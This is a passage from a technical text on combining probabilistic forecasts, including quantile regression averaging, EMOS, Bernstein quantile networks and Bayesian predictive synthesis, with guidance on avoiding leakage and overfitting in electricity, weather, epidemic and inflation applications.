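In the example above, point forecasts work as well as distributions. With the component means as inputs, weights of 0.5 and intercepts of −2.04, −0.50 and 1.04 give the same three quantiles. Distributions are more useful as inputs when changes in their spread help predict how uncertain the outcome is. If B's standard deviation rises from 2 to 3 on an unsettled day, its 90% quantile rises by 1.28, and the combined 90% quantile rises by 0.64. The point-forecast version misses this change because it can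 widen the forecast only when the point forecasts themselves change, for example if the weights are larger at the 90% level than at the 10% level and the forecast wind is strong.

Point forecasts are easier to get than forecast distributions, so forecasters sometimes have dozens of them. They can average the point forecasts and run a single regression on the average, or run a separate regression on each one and average the resulting distributions, either by CDF or by quantile. The software that Lipiecki and Weron describe supports all these versions. In *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron instead replace a large set of point forecasts with a few principal components and use those as predictors.

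When the inputs are distributions, one must also choose which of their quantiles to use. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared three choices for forecasting electricity demand from 13 models, each of which issued nine quantiles. To predict the 90% quantile, the regression can use the 13 models' 90% quantiles, the average of each model's nine quantiles, or all 117 quantiles.

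### Constrained QRA as a linear program

Constrained QRA removes the intercept and requires the weights at each level to be non-negative and sum to one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues solve it as a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Pinball loss has a kink at the outcome, so it is not linear, but one extra variable per past case solves this problem. Write yᵢ for the outcome of case i, qᵢ for the combined quantile and vᵢ for the extra variable. The program is to minimize the sum of the vᵢ, subject to:

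- qᵢ = w₁Q₁ᵢ + … + wₖQₖᵢ
- vᵢ ≥ p × (yᵢ − qᵢ)
- vᵢ ≥ (1 − p) × (qᵢ − yᵢ)
- all weights are non-negative and sum to one.

The larger of the two right-hand sides in the middle lines is always the pinball loss. No other constraint bounds vᵢ from below, so minimization makes it equal to that loss. For an outcome of 11 and equal weights on A and B, the combined 90% quantile is 11.92. The two right-hand sides are then −0.83 and 0.09, so vᵢ equals the pinball loss of 0.09. Standard software finds the global minimum. With the last constraint removed and an intercept added to the first line, the same program fits ordinary QRA.

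Like stacking, constrained QRA cannot correct errors that all components share, because each combined quantile must lie between the lowest and highest component quantiles at its level. In the example, the correct quantiles of 7.96, 9.50 and 11.04 all lie within those limits, but only because A and B differ so much that day. On a day when both have a mean of 10, the combined median must be 10, although the correct median is 9.5.

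In return, the constraint leaves fewer ways to fit noise. The combined forecast cannot move outside the range of the components, even when they reach values absent from the training data. The constraint also sets many weights to exactly zero, as a lasso penalty does. For total demand in New England, between four and seven of the 13 models had a positive weight at each level, and two had zero weight at every level. The weights changed sharply between levels, with one model's weight falling from 0.44 at the 20% level to 0.28 at 30% and zero at 40%. Several of the models were the same type of neural network or decision-tree method with slightly different settings, so exchanging one for another probably made little difference to the loss. A zero weight is therefore weak evidence that a model is poor.

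The constraint does harm when the inputs are averages of each model's quantiles, because every combined quantile must then lie between the lowest and highest of those averages. With A and B, even the 10% and 90% quantiles would have to lie between 8 and 12. In the New England data, adding the constraint to the regression on averages raised the pinball loss for total demand by 29%. But the constraint lowered the loss for each of ten Irish households when all 117 quantiles were inputs, where an unconstrained regression can easily overfit.

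### Weights that need not sum to one

A compromise is to keep the weights non-negative but let their sum vary. In *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020) used this form for British forecasts of deaths and hospital patients. They gave each model the same weight at every quantile level and included no intercept. If every model forecasts 25% too many patients, weights that sum to 0.8 remove the bias. The combined quantiles cannot cross, because the weights are non-negative and do not change between levels.

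This correction was very effective when all the models had been wrong in the same way, as they had for intensive-care beds in Scotland. It failed when developers revised a model. Suppose a model forecast 1,000 occupied beds when there were 500, so its fitted weight is 0.5. If the developers then fix the fault and the new version forecasts 520 for the same date, the regression still halves the forecast, to 260.

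Bowman and colleagues tried a correction called shifted QRA. It moves each model's new forecasts up or down so that the median at the start of the forecast period matches the value in the training forecasts. In this example, it adds 480 to the new forecasts, and the regression gives 500 again. For one set of forecasts in May 2020, the shift improved the average score for three of the four quantities. But it corrects only the starting level. If the revised model predicts a rise of 52 patients next week, the combined forecast rises by only 26, because the old weight still applies to the change.

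### From one weight per model to a full matrix

Wang, Zhang and colleagues differed from Bowman and colleagues on whether a model's weight may vary by level. In *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) order the options by flexibility. In all of them, the weights are non-negative and sum to one for each output level. The last column uses forecasts A and B with three quantiles each.

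| Type | Combined quantile at level p | Weights for 6 models and 99 levels | Possible range at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: one weight per model | Σⱼ wⱼQⱼ(p) | 6 | 9.28 to 14.56 |
| Medium: one per model and level | Σⱼ wⱼ(p)Qⱼ(p) | 594 | 9.28 to 14.56 |
| Fine: one per model, output level and input level | Σⱼ Σₛ wⱼ(p, s)Qⱼ(s) | 58,806 | 6.72 to 14.56 |

Coarse weights produce a quantile average, so Normal components always give a Normal result. The combined distribution also has thinner tails than the thickest-tailed component, even if that component's tails are correct. Medium weights remove both restrictions. If B has a weight of 0.5 at the 10% and 50% levels and 1 at the 90% level, the combined quantiles are 8.08, 10.00 and 14.56. This distribution has a long upper tail, although neither component does. Constrained QRA uses medium weights when its inputs are the quantiles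 at the target level.

Fine weights use every input quantile to predict every output quantile, like the coefficient surfaces in Pegoraro and Beraha's functional regression, but with non-negative values. They can partly correct a shared bias. If outcomes centre on 7, a weight of 0.78 on A's 10% quantile and 0.22 on its median gives a combined median of 7.00, whereas no coarse or medium weights can bring the median below 8. Fine weights still cannot produce a 10% quantile below A's 6.72, which limits the correction in the lower tail. They can also help when a component's estimate at one level is unstable, since neighbouring levels can replace it.

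Each type of weight can be global (the same for all cases) or local (dependent on the inputs of the case). For local weights, Fakoor and colleagues use a neural network that computes a score for each weight from the features of a case, such as temperature and season. A softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to one without an explicit constraint. For example, scores of 2 for A and 0 for B give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. In stormy weather the scores might be reversed, which would also reverse the weights.

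The fitting procedure minimizes the total pinball loss over all levels, using each component's forecasts for cases it was not trained on. A linear program could find global weights, but for large data sets Fakoor and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters using small random batches of cases.

They call the version with local, fine weights deep quantile aggregation and plot its weights for two data sets. For the power plant data, most of the weight lay near the matching level, so a component's 90% quantile mainly affected the combined 90% quantile. For the concrete strength data, the weights were spread over many neighbouring levels. When local medium weights were used on the concrete data, the models that received weight mostly differed from case to case, but each was used at nearly all levels. For such data, letting the weights depend on the case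 seems more important than letting them depend on the level.

### Keeping the quantiles in order

Combined quantiles can cross when the weights vary by level, even if the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If B has all the weight at the 10% level and A has all of it at the 90% level, the combined 10% quantile is 9.44 and the combined 90% quantile is 9.28.

Fakoor and colleagues discourage crossing with a penalty during fitting. For every pair of levels p < r, it adds

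max(0, Q(p) − Q(r) + δ)

to the loss, multiplied by a constant that controls its strength. The margin δ asks for a gap between the quantiles, not just the correct order. With a margin of 0.3, the crossed pair above has a penalty of 0.16 + 0.3 = 0.46.

A single margin for all pairs would be too large for neighbouring levels or too small for distant ones. Each margin is therefore proportional to the gap between the error quantiles at the same two levels, where the errors are those of the average of the component medians on past cases. If the 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors are −1.5 and 1.5, the gap is 3, and a constant of proportionality of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.3.

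The penalty makes crossing less common but cannot rule it out for new inputs, so any crossed quantiles must be put back in order afterwards. Besides sorting and projection, Fakoor and colleagues propose a min-max sweep, which leaves the median unchanged and moves outwards from it. Above the median, the sweep replaces each quantile with the largest value reached so far, and below the median with the smallest. It runs very fast on the hardware used for neural networks.

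Sorting and projection can never increase the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome. The sweep has no such guarantee. Take a raw output of 6.0, 9.5 and 9.1 at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels, and an outcome of 9. The 10% quantile is the same after every repair, so only the losses at the other two levels matter:

| Repair | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Pinball loss at these two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
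| None | 9.5 | 9.1 | 0.26 |
| Sorting | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| Projection | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.18 |
| Min-max sweep | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.30 |

The sweep relies entirely on the median, which was the less accurate of the two quantiles here.

One can also repair crossed quantiles during fitting, so that the weights minimize the loss of the repaired quantiles. This may improve accuracy, since the forecaster will use the repaired quantiles. But the guarantee for sorting and projection covers only a repair made after fitting. Where crossing is rare, the extra work may not be worthwhile. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found crossing in very few periods and simply rearranged the quantiles.

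### Ensemble model output statistics

Crossing cannot occur if the regression predicts the parameters of a distribution instead of separate quantiles. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is a method of this kind that Tilmann Gneiting and co-authors introduced for weather forecasts in 2005. It assumes that the outcome is Normal, with

mean = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ and variance = c + d × S²

where x₁ to xₖ are the components' point forecasts, S² is the variance among them, and c and d are non-negative. All the coefficients come from minimizing the average CRPS.

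For A and B, the point forecasts are 8 and 12, so S² is 4. With a = −0.5, both b coefficients equal to 0.5, c = 1.04 and d = 0.1, the combined forecast is Normal with mean 9.5 and standard deviation 1.2. If the point forecasts were 6 and 14, S² would be 16 and the standard deviation would rise to 1.62. If they agreed, it would fall to 1.02. Linear QRA, like the functional regression, cannot respond to the size of a disagreement in this way.

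With two components, EMOS also has only five coefficients, while QRA at 23 levels has 69. However, EMOS assumes a shape for the forecast distribution. A Normal forecast, for example, cannot have a long upper tail or two peaks, and it can give positive probability to negative wind speeds.

This form of EMOS also does not use the spread of each component forecast. Bowman and colleagues used only the component medians as inputs and recommended extending the method to the other quantiles. A simple extension would add the average component variance as another term in the variance equation.

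### Bernstein polynomials

A more flexible distribution needs more parameters. Bremnes, in *Ensemble Postprocessing Using Quantile Function Regression Based on Neural Networks* (2020), writes the quantile function as a Bernstein polynomial:

Q(p) = a₀B₀(p) + a₁B₁(p) + … + a_dB_d(p)

where Bⱼ(p) is pʲ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ʲ times the number of ways to choose j items from d. Each Bⱼ is a smooth bump that is largest around p = j/d, so each coefficient mainly affects one part of the distribution. A neural network computes the coefficients from the inputs.

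With d = 2, the formula is

Q(p) = a₀(1 − p)² + 2a₁p(1 − p) + a₂p²

Coefficients of 6, 9 and 13 give quantiles of 6.61, 9.25 and 12.21 at the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. Coefficients in non-decreasing order guarantee a valid quantile function for polynomials of any degree, as they do for the splines in the functional regression.

In the method Bremnes calls "quantile function regression", the response is a single observed wind speed and only the output is a quantile function. Pegoraro and Beraha's method, by contrast, is a regression on observed quantile functions. Bremnes's network is trained by minimizing pinball loss averaged over many quantile levels, as QRA would be if a single model covered all levels. Later papers, including *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (2023), use the name "Bernstein quantile network", which avoids confusion between the two methods.

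Bremnes applied the method to 125 Norwegian weather stations. The inputs were the station's identity and 51 wind speeds from repeated runs of a European weather model, sorted from lowest to highest. The chosen network had 7,217 weights, produced nine coefficients, and was trained on 49,883 cases. Quantiles of the component forecasts could replace the sorted wind speeds, but few forecasters who combine models have that many cases.

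Bremnes did not force the coefficients to be in order. Ten networks, trained from different random starting points, each produced crossed quantiles in at most 0.22% of test cases, and averaging their coefficients removed every crossing. Later versions make crossing impossible. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) explains that the network estimates the differences between neighbouring coefficients and passes them through a softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive. This turns a raw output of −2 into an increase of 0.13, and a raw output of 3 into an increase of 3.05.

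If several Bernstein forecasts have the same degree, they share the same polynomials Bⱼ, so averaging their coefficients is the same as averaging their quantile functions. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) uses this fact to combine networks.

The main weakness is in the tails. The distribution is limited to values between a₀ and a_d, so the forecast with coefficients 6, 9 and 13 gives zero probability to a wind speed above 13. An outcome of 13.1 would have an infinite log score but only a modest CRPS. Bremnes recommends caution with extreme quantiles for this reason, though the limits also prevent unrealistically high values.

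### Bayesian predictive synthesis

QRA and Bernstein networks treat the components' quantiles as ordinary numbers in a regression. Bayesian predictive synthesis instead treats each component forecast as an uncertain predictor. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, write the combined density as

p(y | h₁, …, hₖ) = ∫ α(y | x₁, …, xₖ) h₁(x₁) … hₖ(xₖ) dx₁ … dxₖ

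Here hⱼ is the density that component j issued, and xⱼ is an unobserved value drawn from it. The synthesis function, α, is the distribution the forecaster would give to the outcome if each component j had forecast exactly xⱼ. To draw from the combined forecast, one draws a value independently from each hⱼ, enters these values into α, and draws the outcome from the resulting distribution.

The simplest synthesis function is a linear regression with Normal errors. For two components,

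y = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + error, where the error has variance v

If the components have means m₁ and m₂ and variances s₁² and s₂², the combined forecast has

mean = θ₀ + θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂ and variance = v + θ₁²s₁² + θ₂²s₂²

With θ₀ = −0.5, both weights equal to 0.5 and v = 0.19, forecasts A and B combine into a Normal distribution with mean 9.5 and variance 0.19 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.44, so the standard deviation is again 1.2. If B's standard deviation rose from 2 to 4, the combined standard deviation would rise to 2.11. Each forecast adds its variance times its squared weight to the combined variance, so its uncertainty widens the result even if its weight is negative.

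The same formula covers several other combinations, depending on α. If α selects one of the drawn values at random, with fixed probabilities, the formula gives a linear pool. Bayesian model averaging and stacking of densities set those probabilities in different ways. The quantile average differs because it uses the same random probability level for all components instead of drawing from them independently. Averaging independent draws from A and B with equal weights, with no intercept or error term, gives a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 1.5 for the quantile average. The error variance v can widen this distribution but cannot narrow it, so the weights must be smaller if the components are much too wide.

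The coefficients account for dependence between components even though the draws are independent. Suppose the outcome and both unobserved values have variance 1 in the forecaster's prior, and each value has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. If the two values have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, both weights are 0.5 and v is 0.20. If that correlation is 0.95, the weights fall to 0.41 and v rises to 0.34, because the second component adds little to the first. Weights can also be negative. If the values' correlations with the outcome are 0.8 and 0.6, and their correlation with each other is 0.9, the weights are 1.37 and −0.63.

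The theory behind the formula starts with a forecaster who states a prior for the outcome and an expectation of the product of the component densities, but not a full model of how the forecasts arise. McAlinn and West cite a theorem that some full Bayesian models consistent with these statements give a combined density of the form above. Because the theorem does not specify α, it shows that many combinations are compatible with Bayesian reasoning but gives little help in choosing between them.

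McAlinn and West estimate the coefficients from past data and let them change over time. Each period's coefficients equal those of the previous period plus a random step, and a discount factor controls the typical size of the steps. The error variance can change too. For forecasts several periods ahead, they fit a separate synthesis model for each horizon, because a component that forecasts well one quarter ahead may forecast poorly one year ahead.

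This method takes more computation than QRA because the values xⱼ are unobserved. During fitting, a simulation algorithm alternates between drawing these values and drawing the coefficients. The past outcomes help determine which values are plausible, so the algorithm does not draw them from the component forecasts alone. For a new case, the outcome is unknown, so the algorithm draws xⱼ directly from the component forecasts.

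### Synthesis for separate quantiles

A linear synthesis with Normal components always gives a Normal forecast when the coefficients are known, so it may miss an asymmetric risk such as a sudden rise in inflation. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, therefore fit a separate synthesis at each probability level. The outcome is a linear function of the components' quantiles at that level, plus an error that follows an asymmetric Laplace distribution. The density of an error e is

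[p(1 − p)/σ] × exp(−(pinball loss of e at level p)/σ)

where σ sets the scale. The negative logarithm of this density is the pinball loss divided by σ, plus a term that does not depend on e. For a fixed scale, maximizing the likelihood is thus the same as minimizing pinball loss, and the model is a Bayesian form of QRA with weights that change over time.

The unobserved predictor for B is now its 90% quantile, rather than a possible wind speed drawn from its whole distribution as in McAlinn and West's version. There is some uncertainty about where that quantile lies, which a Bayesian component model can supply, for example as an estimate of 14.56 with a standard error of 0.5. When an archive contains only the estimate, as many do, the standard error is effectively zero, and the main remaining differences from QRA are the prior and the changing weights.

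Kobayashi and colleagues combined four models of US inflation at 19 quantile levels, from 5% to 95%. The models used different sets of predictors, such as past inflation, long-term expectations and import prices. Each model started with a weight of 0.25, and a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter let the weights adapt quickly. Two models ended up with negative or near-zero weights. The basic model has separate coefficients for each level, so the quantiles can cross. An extended version for several countries links the weights through shared factors, so evidence from one country can affect the weights in another.

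The asymmetric Laplace distribution is a tool for estimating a quantile, not a realistic model of the errors. Its skewness depends on the chosen quantile level, so the fits at 10% and 90% assume incompatible distributions for the same outcome. *exdqlm* (De Leon, Barata and colleagues, 2026) describes software for time-varying quantile regression that uses an extended version of this distribution with an extra skewness parameter. The software can also merge separately fitted quantiles into one predictive distribution.

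### Mixtures whose weights depend on the outcome

Some components are reliable for only part of the range, as when A describes ordinary winds well but B might be better for storms. A linear pool gives B the same weight everywhere, so it cannot use B's upper tail without including the rest of B's distribution. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, let the weights depend on the values drawn from the components. To simulate the combined forecast, one might draw 8.4 from A and 12.9 from B, calculate the weights for that pair, and select one of the two values with those probabilities. The simplest form also includes a baseline density, which covers outcomes to which no component gives much probability.

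An earlier version by Johnson and West gave each component a bell-shaped weight function:

wₖ(x) = qₖ × exp(−(x − μₖ)²/(2τₖ²))

The weight is largest at μₖ and decreases away from it at a rate that depends on the width τₖ. The baseline receives the remaining weight. Matano and Irie show that this form is restrictive, because the maximum weights qₖ must sum to one across the components. For example, the bell-shaped functions cannot closely approximate a rule that gives A all the weight below 10 and B all the weight above 10, because a maximum of 0.5 for A leaves at most 0.5 for B everywhere.

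Narrowing the bell also fails to concentrate a component's influence, because it reduces the component's total weight. If a component is Normal with standard deviation s and its weight function is centred on its mean, its total weight is qₖ × √(τₖ²/(τₖ² + s²)). This is 71% of qₖ when τₖ equals s, and 32% when τₖ is a third of s. The rest goes to the baseline, not to the other components. In simulations, the estimated widths often became so large that the weights were almost constant, which turns the method back into a linear pool.

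Matano and Irie replace the bell-shaped functions with softmax weights, which can switch from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the drawn values change. They also give each component its own bias and additional variance, so a drawn value of 12.9 might become a Normal distribution with mean 12.4 and standard deviation 0.5. This adjustment lets them include forecasts that have no distribution. Their application uses an expert's forecasts of cinema revenue, reported as quantiles without a measure of uncertainty, and the added variance turns each number into a smooth density.

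The additional flexibility makes the parameters harder to interpret. If the combined forecast is too low in the upper tail, the model can either move B upwards or give B more weight there, and both adjustments may fit the data about equally well. Matano and Irie use informative priors to keep the bias and variance adjustments small, so that the weights still show which component matters in which range.

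## Fitting a combination without overfitting or leakage

Leakage and overfitting are common problems when fitting a combination. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date enters the fit, which makes some components look better than they are. Overfitting occurs when the coefficients reflect chance patterns in the training cases that will not recur.

### The order of work

1. Put every component on the same grid of probability levels. Interpolating between reported quantiles is usually safe, but if one component reports nothing outside the 5% and 95% levels, a 99-level grid forces the forecaster to invent its tails.
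2. For each past case, collect the forecast that each component made before the outcome was known. If no archive exists, recreate these forecasts by refitting each component on the data available at each past date.
3. Fit the combination on those forecasts and their outcomes, leaving out the most recent part.
4. Use the recent part to choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty. Then refit on both parts with the chosen settings.
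5. Freeze the component designs, the settings and the refitting schedule before looking at any test data.

The second step takes the most computation, since refitting weekly over 350 past days means fitting every component 50 times. It also uses up data. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, divide their monthly US economic data into 120 months for fitting the components, 480 for estimating the weights and 120 for testing.

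Even when the rules are frozen, the coefficients can still change as outcomes arrive. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) fixed their main methods by 3 May 2021 and evaluated them unchanged until March 2022. They advise caution about one later experiment because they designed it after the evaluation had begun.

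### A timetable with dates

In a rolling-origin design, the forecast date moves forward through the data, and each fit uses only what was known by then. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* applies this design to three models of British prices and a QRA that combines them:

| Dates | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 – 30 June 2024 | First fit of the component models |
| 1 July – 31 December 2024 | Choice of component designs, and first out-of-sample forecasts for fitting the combination |
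| 1 November – 31 December 2024 | Choice of a penalty for the combination |
| 1 January – 31 December 2025 | Test, with weekly refits |

The models issued their forecasts for day D at 09:20 on the day before, and all training data ended on day D − 2. With weekly blocks that start on 1 January, the combination's timetable is:

| Days to forecast | First forecast issued | Combination fitted on | Training days |
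|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 January 2025 | 31 December | 1 July – 30 December | 183 |
| 8–14 January | 7 January | 1 July – 6 January | 190 |
| 15–21 January | 14 January | 1 July – 13 January | 197 |

Each outcome enters the training data only after it has been used for testing. The delay grows with the forecast horizon. A four-week-ahead Covid-19 forecast issued on Monday 3 May 2021 covered the week ending 29 May, so nobody could train on it before 31 May.

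### How leakage arises

The most damaging leak comes from skipping the second step and using the components' fitted values for their own training data. Suppose each day's wind is Normal with standard deviation 1 around a mean that depends on the weather pattern. A calibrated model issues this distribution. A lookup model finds the most similar day in its records and issues a Normal distribution centred on that day's wind, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

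For a day that is already in the records, the most similar day is the day itself, so the lookup model's centre is exactly right. For a new day, the best match has the same mean but its own random deviation, and the centre misses by an error with standard deviation 1.41. Stacking the two models by CRPS gives:

| Forecasts used to fit the weights | CRPS, calibrated model | CRPS, lookup model | Weight on lookup model | CRPS of the pool on new days |
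|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 0.56 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Out-of-sample | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.56 |

Fitting the weights to in-sample forecasts gives all the weight to the most overfitted model and nearly doubles the error on new days. More data would not help, because the lookup model reproduces any number of records perfectly.

Other leaks are harder to notice. Agencies revise their data, and Ray and colleagues warn that the ranking of components can change dramatically between the first reports and the revised ones. They therefore trained each past combination on the version of the data available at the time. Random cross-validation can also leak. If Tuesday is in the validation set while Monday and Wednesday are in the training set, a storm that lasts all three days appears in both. Holding out blocks of consecutive weeks reduces this problem.

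The electricity study acknowledges a mild leak in its timetable. It used the second half of 2024 both to choose the design of one component, a neural network, and to train the combination. Because the design was chosen for its success in those months, the network probably performs slightly better in them than it will later, so its first weights may be a little too high. The 2025 test is still valid because no 2025 outcome influenced a forecast made before that outcome.

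### Counting coefficients

Overfitting depends on how many coefficients the data have to determine. With four components, the counts are:

| Method | Calculation | Free coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None estimated | 0 |
| Stacking | Four weights that sum to one | 3 |
| QRA at 99 levels, with intercepts | 99 × (4 + 1) | 495 |
| Quantile-function regression, 20 spline functions | 4 × 20 × 20 + 20 | 1,620 |

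A training set of about 350 days provides more than 100 days per coefficient for stacking, but less than one for either regression.

The total number of coefficients overstates the risk of overfitting. For each quantile, QRA estimates five coefficients from 350 outcomes. That is ample data at the median, but only three or four outcomes should fall below the 1% quantile. In quantile-function regression, each day supplies a whole curve, so each of the 20 output coefficients depends on 81 numbers estimated from 350 days. If every component is Normal, only its mean and standard deviation matter, and the 81 numbers reduce to 9. A penalty reduces the effective number further.

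For point forecasts, under conditions favourable to least squares, estimating weights for m forecasts from T cases raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T (Elliott and Liao, 2025, *Combining Forecasts*). For four forecasts and 350 days, the increase is 0.9%. By the same arithmetic, 81 unpenalized coefficients would add at least 23%.

### Why a good training fit proves little

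Setting one component's coefficient to 1 and everything else to 0 turns QRA into that component. The settings allowed in fitting include this one, so the fitted combination cannot have a higher training loss than the best component. The same is true of stacking and, apart from the spline approximation, of quantile-function regression.

The argument holds only if fitting and comparison use the same loss and the regression has no penalty. A regression fitted by pinball loss can have a worse log score than a component, and a penalty may raise the training loss by shrinking the coefficients.

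The argument holds even for useless predictors. A fifth component made of random numbers would usually lower the training loss a little further, but its coefficient would add noise to every new forecast.

Elliott and Liao compared estimated weights with the simple average on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. The estimated weights necessarily beat the simple average in every group on the data used for fitting, but the simple average was more accurate out of sample in about half of the groups.

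### The forecast combination puzzle

The forecast combination puzzle is the repeated finding that estimated weights often fail to beat equal weights, though in theory they should. One explanation is that estimating the weights adds a small error, but the possible gain from better weights is even smaller. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) traces this explanation to a 2009 paper by Smith and Wallis. If equal weights are ideal, using estimated weights raises the mean squared error by roughly the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts.

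Elliott and Liao explain why the gain is often small. In the GDP survey, forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair's errors were positively correlated, most of them strongly. When forecasts are this alike, the choice of weights matters little. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum.

For distributions, Zischke and colleagues show that estimating the weights adds no variability to the expected score "at first order", meaning in the largest term that remains as the sample grows. This is because the score is flat near its best point. In the running example, the average CRPS of a linear pool of A and B rises by 2.37 times the squared error in the weight, so an error of 0.1 raises it by 0.024 and an error of 0.05 by only 0.006.

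Errors in the components' parameters matter more than errors in the pool's weight. Each component's parameters optimize its own score, not the pool's, so the pool's score is not flat with respect to them. In simulations with 500 to 2,000 observations, a pool with an estimated weight performed almost exactly like one with the ideal weight, as long as the same score was used for fitting and evaluation.

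These results don't rule out a real loss of accuracy from estimating the weights. Elliott and Liao consider a smaller, second-order loss, which shrinks quickly with three weights but can be large with hundreds of coefficients. The large-sample theory does not guarantee that it will be small with 495 coefficients and 350 days.

Frazier and colleagues add that standard significance tests seldom detect real differences. In one simulation, where the ideal weight on the first of two components was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. A study that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a real one.

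One proposal is to estimate the component parameters and the weights together, rather than estimating the weights in the usual second step, so that each component adapts to its role in the pool. In a test on daily S&P 500 returns that pooled two volatility models, the average log score (higher is better) was 3.360 for joint estimation, 3.348 for equal weights and 3.346 for weights estimated in a second step.

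The theory favours joint estimation in large samples when the same score is used for fitting and evaluation. When Zischke and colleagues tested a different pair of models for the same index on 2017–2021, joint estimation raised the log score from 3.19 to 3.29. The advantage can disappear when the two scores differ. Two-step estimation did slightly better than joint estimation, 0.131 against 0.124, when pools were fitted to a score that concentrates on the lowest 10% of returns but evaluated on the lowest 20%. Joint estimation also requires access to the models, which a forecaster who receives only other teams' quantiles does not have.

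### When estimated weights should pay

Estimated weights should outperform equal weights when the gain from ideal weights exceeds the error added by estimating them. Suppose two unbiased point forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8. The ideal weights are 0.72 and 0.28, and equal weights give an error variance 2.3% higher. Estimating one weight raises the error variance by a fraction of about 1/T, where T is the number of past cases, so estimated weights should do better only with more than about 43 past cases.

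Trained weights improve more on equal weights when some components are clearly and persistently better than others. Ray and colleagues found that some Covid-19 models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so past scores were a poor guide to future performance. They recommend equal weights in such conditions, and trained weights when some forecasters have a stable record of good performance.

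Correcting a fault that all components share often improves the combination more than unequal weights do. In the QRA example, the quantile average of A and B had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the outcome's true mean and standard deviation were 9.5 and 1.2. Correcting both lowers the expected CRPS from 0.74 to 0.68, or 8%. This takes only two coefficients, a shift and a scaling of the equal-weight average, and both can be estimated well from 350 days of data.

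The upper bounds that Dombry and Zaoui derive for the CRPS also rise with the number of candidate models. With 350 validation cases, going from four models to eight raises the bound by about 15% for selecting one model and by about 40% for fitting a linear pool. These are worst-case limits, so they indicate how the risk grows, not how large it is.

### Remedies and their costs

A penalty on large coefficients reduces their variance but biases them towards zero. It helps little when the data determine the coefficients well. In the electricity study, with four coefficients per level and over 4,000 hourly outcomes at the first fit, a tuned lasso penalty changed the test CRPS only from 5.1383 to 5.1382. The study cites reductions of 2–3% in pinball loss from penalized QRA with large pools of point forecasts.

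**Shrinking towards equal weights.** The "egalitarian lasso" of Diebold and Shin penalizes each weight's distance from 1/N, where N is the number of components. A heavy penalty leads to the simple average, as in the version of quantile-function regression that predicts departures from the quantile average. Lee and Lee note that the lasso selects unreliably among highly correlated forecasts, and they use each forecast's deviation from the average as a predictor in place of the forecast itself. QRA can use the same kind of predictor at each quantile level.

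In the CRPS example with A and B, a weight of w = 0.87 on B fitted the single past case best. Adding a penalty of 2.37 × (w − ½)², which has the same curvature as the score, moves the weight halfway back to ½, giving 0.69. Shrinkage is a disadvantage when one component really is much better, because it keeps giving weight to the others.

**Sharing weights across levels.** QRA needs 103 coefficients instead of 495 if it uses the same four weights at every level but keeps separate intercepts. Sharing weights loses information when the components are strong at different levels. In a two-model version of the electricity combination, a quantile regression forest typically received more weight than the neural network in both tails, but less in the centre. *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) simplifies QRA with order constraints,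 which also select predictors without a penalty strength to tune.

Weights estimated over a long window are more stable but adapt more slowly than weights estimated over a short one. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) compares full-sample weights with weights from a rolling 24-month window for this reason. By Elliott and Liao's formula, halving a 350-day window doubles the accuracy lost by estimating four weights, from 0.9% to 1.7%, so the shorter window is worthwhile only if the recent data are noticeably more relevant.

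### Symptoms of a bad fit

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Training loss far below validation loss | Overfitting |
| Validation loss far below the loss on live forecasts, or nearly all the weight on the most flexible component | Leakage |
| Large coefficients of opposite sign, or weights that change places at each refit while the combined forecast hardly moves | Near-duplicate components |
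| Jumps in the combined forecast when a component drops out, or rankings that change on shared cases | Missing forecasts |
| Errors that grow with time since the last fit, or recent outcomes mostly on one side of the median | Changing conditions |

Near-duplicate components may not harm the combined forecast for months, until the difference between them grows. Suppose two components usually differ by 0.1 metres per second. Coefficients of 3.25 and −2.75 then give a forecast within 0.3 of the one from 0.25 and 0.25, so both pairs fit the training data almost equally well. If a software update widens the difference to 2, the two forecasts differ by 6. A ridge penalty, which grows with the squared coefficients, favours the smaller pair. Averaging the near-duplicates into one component before fitting avoids the problem, because they then share a single coefficient.

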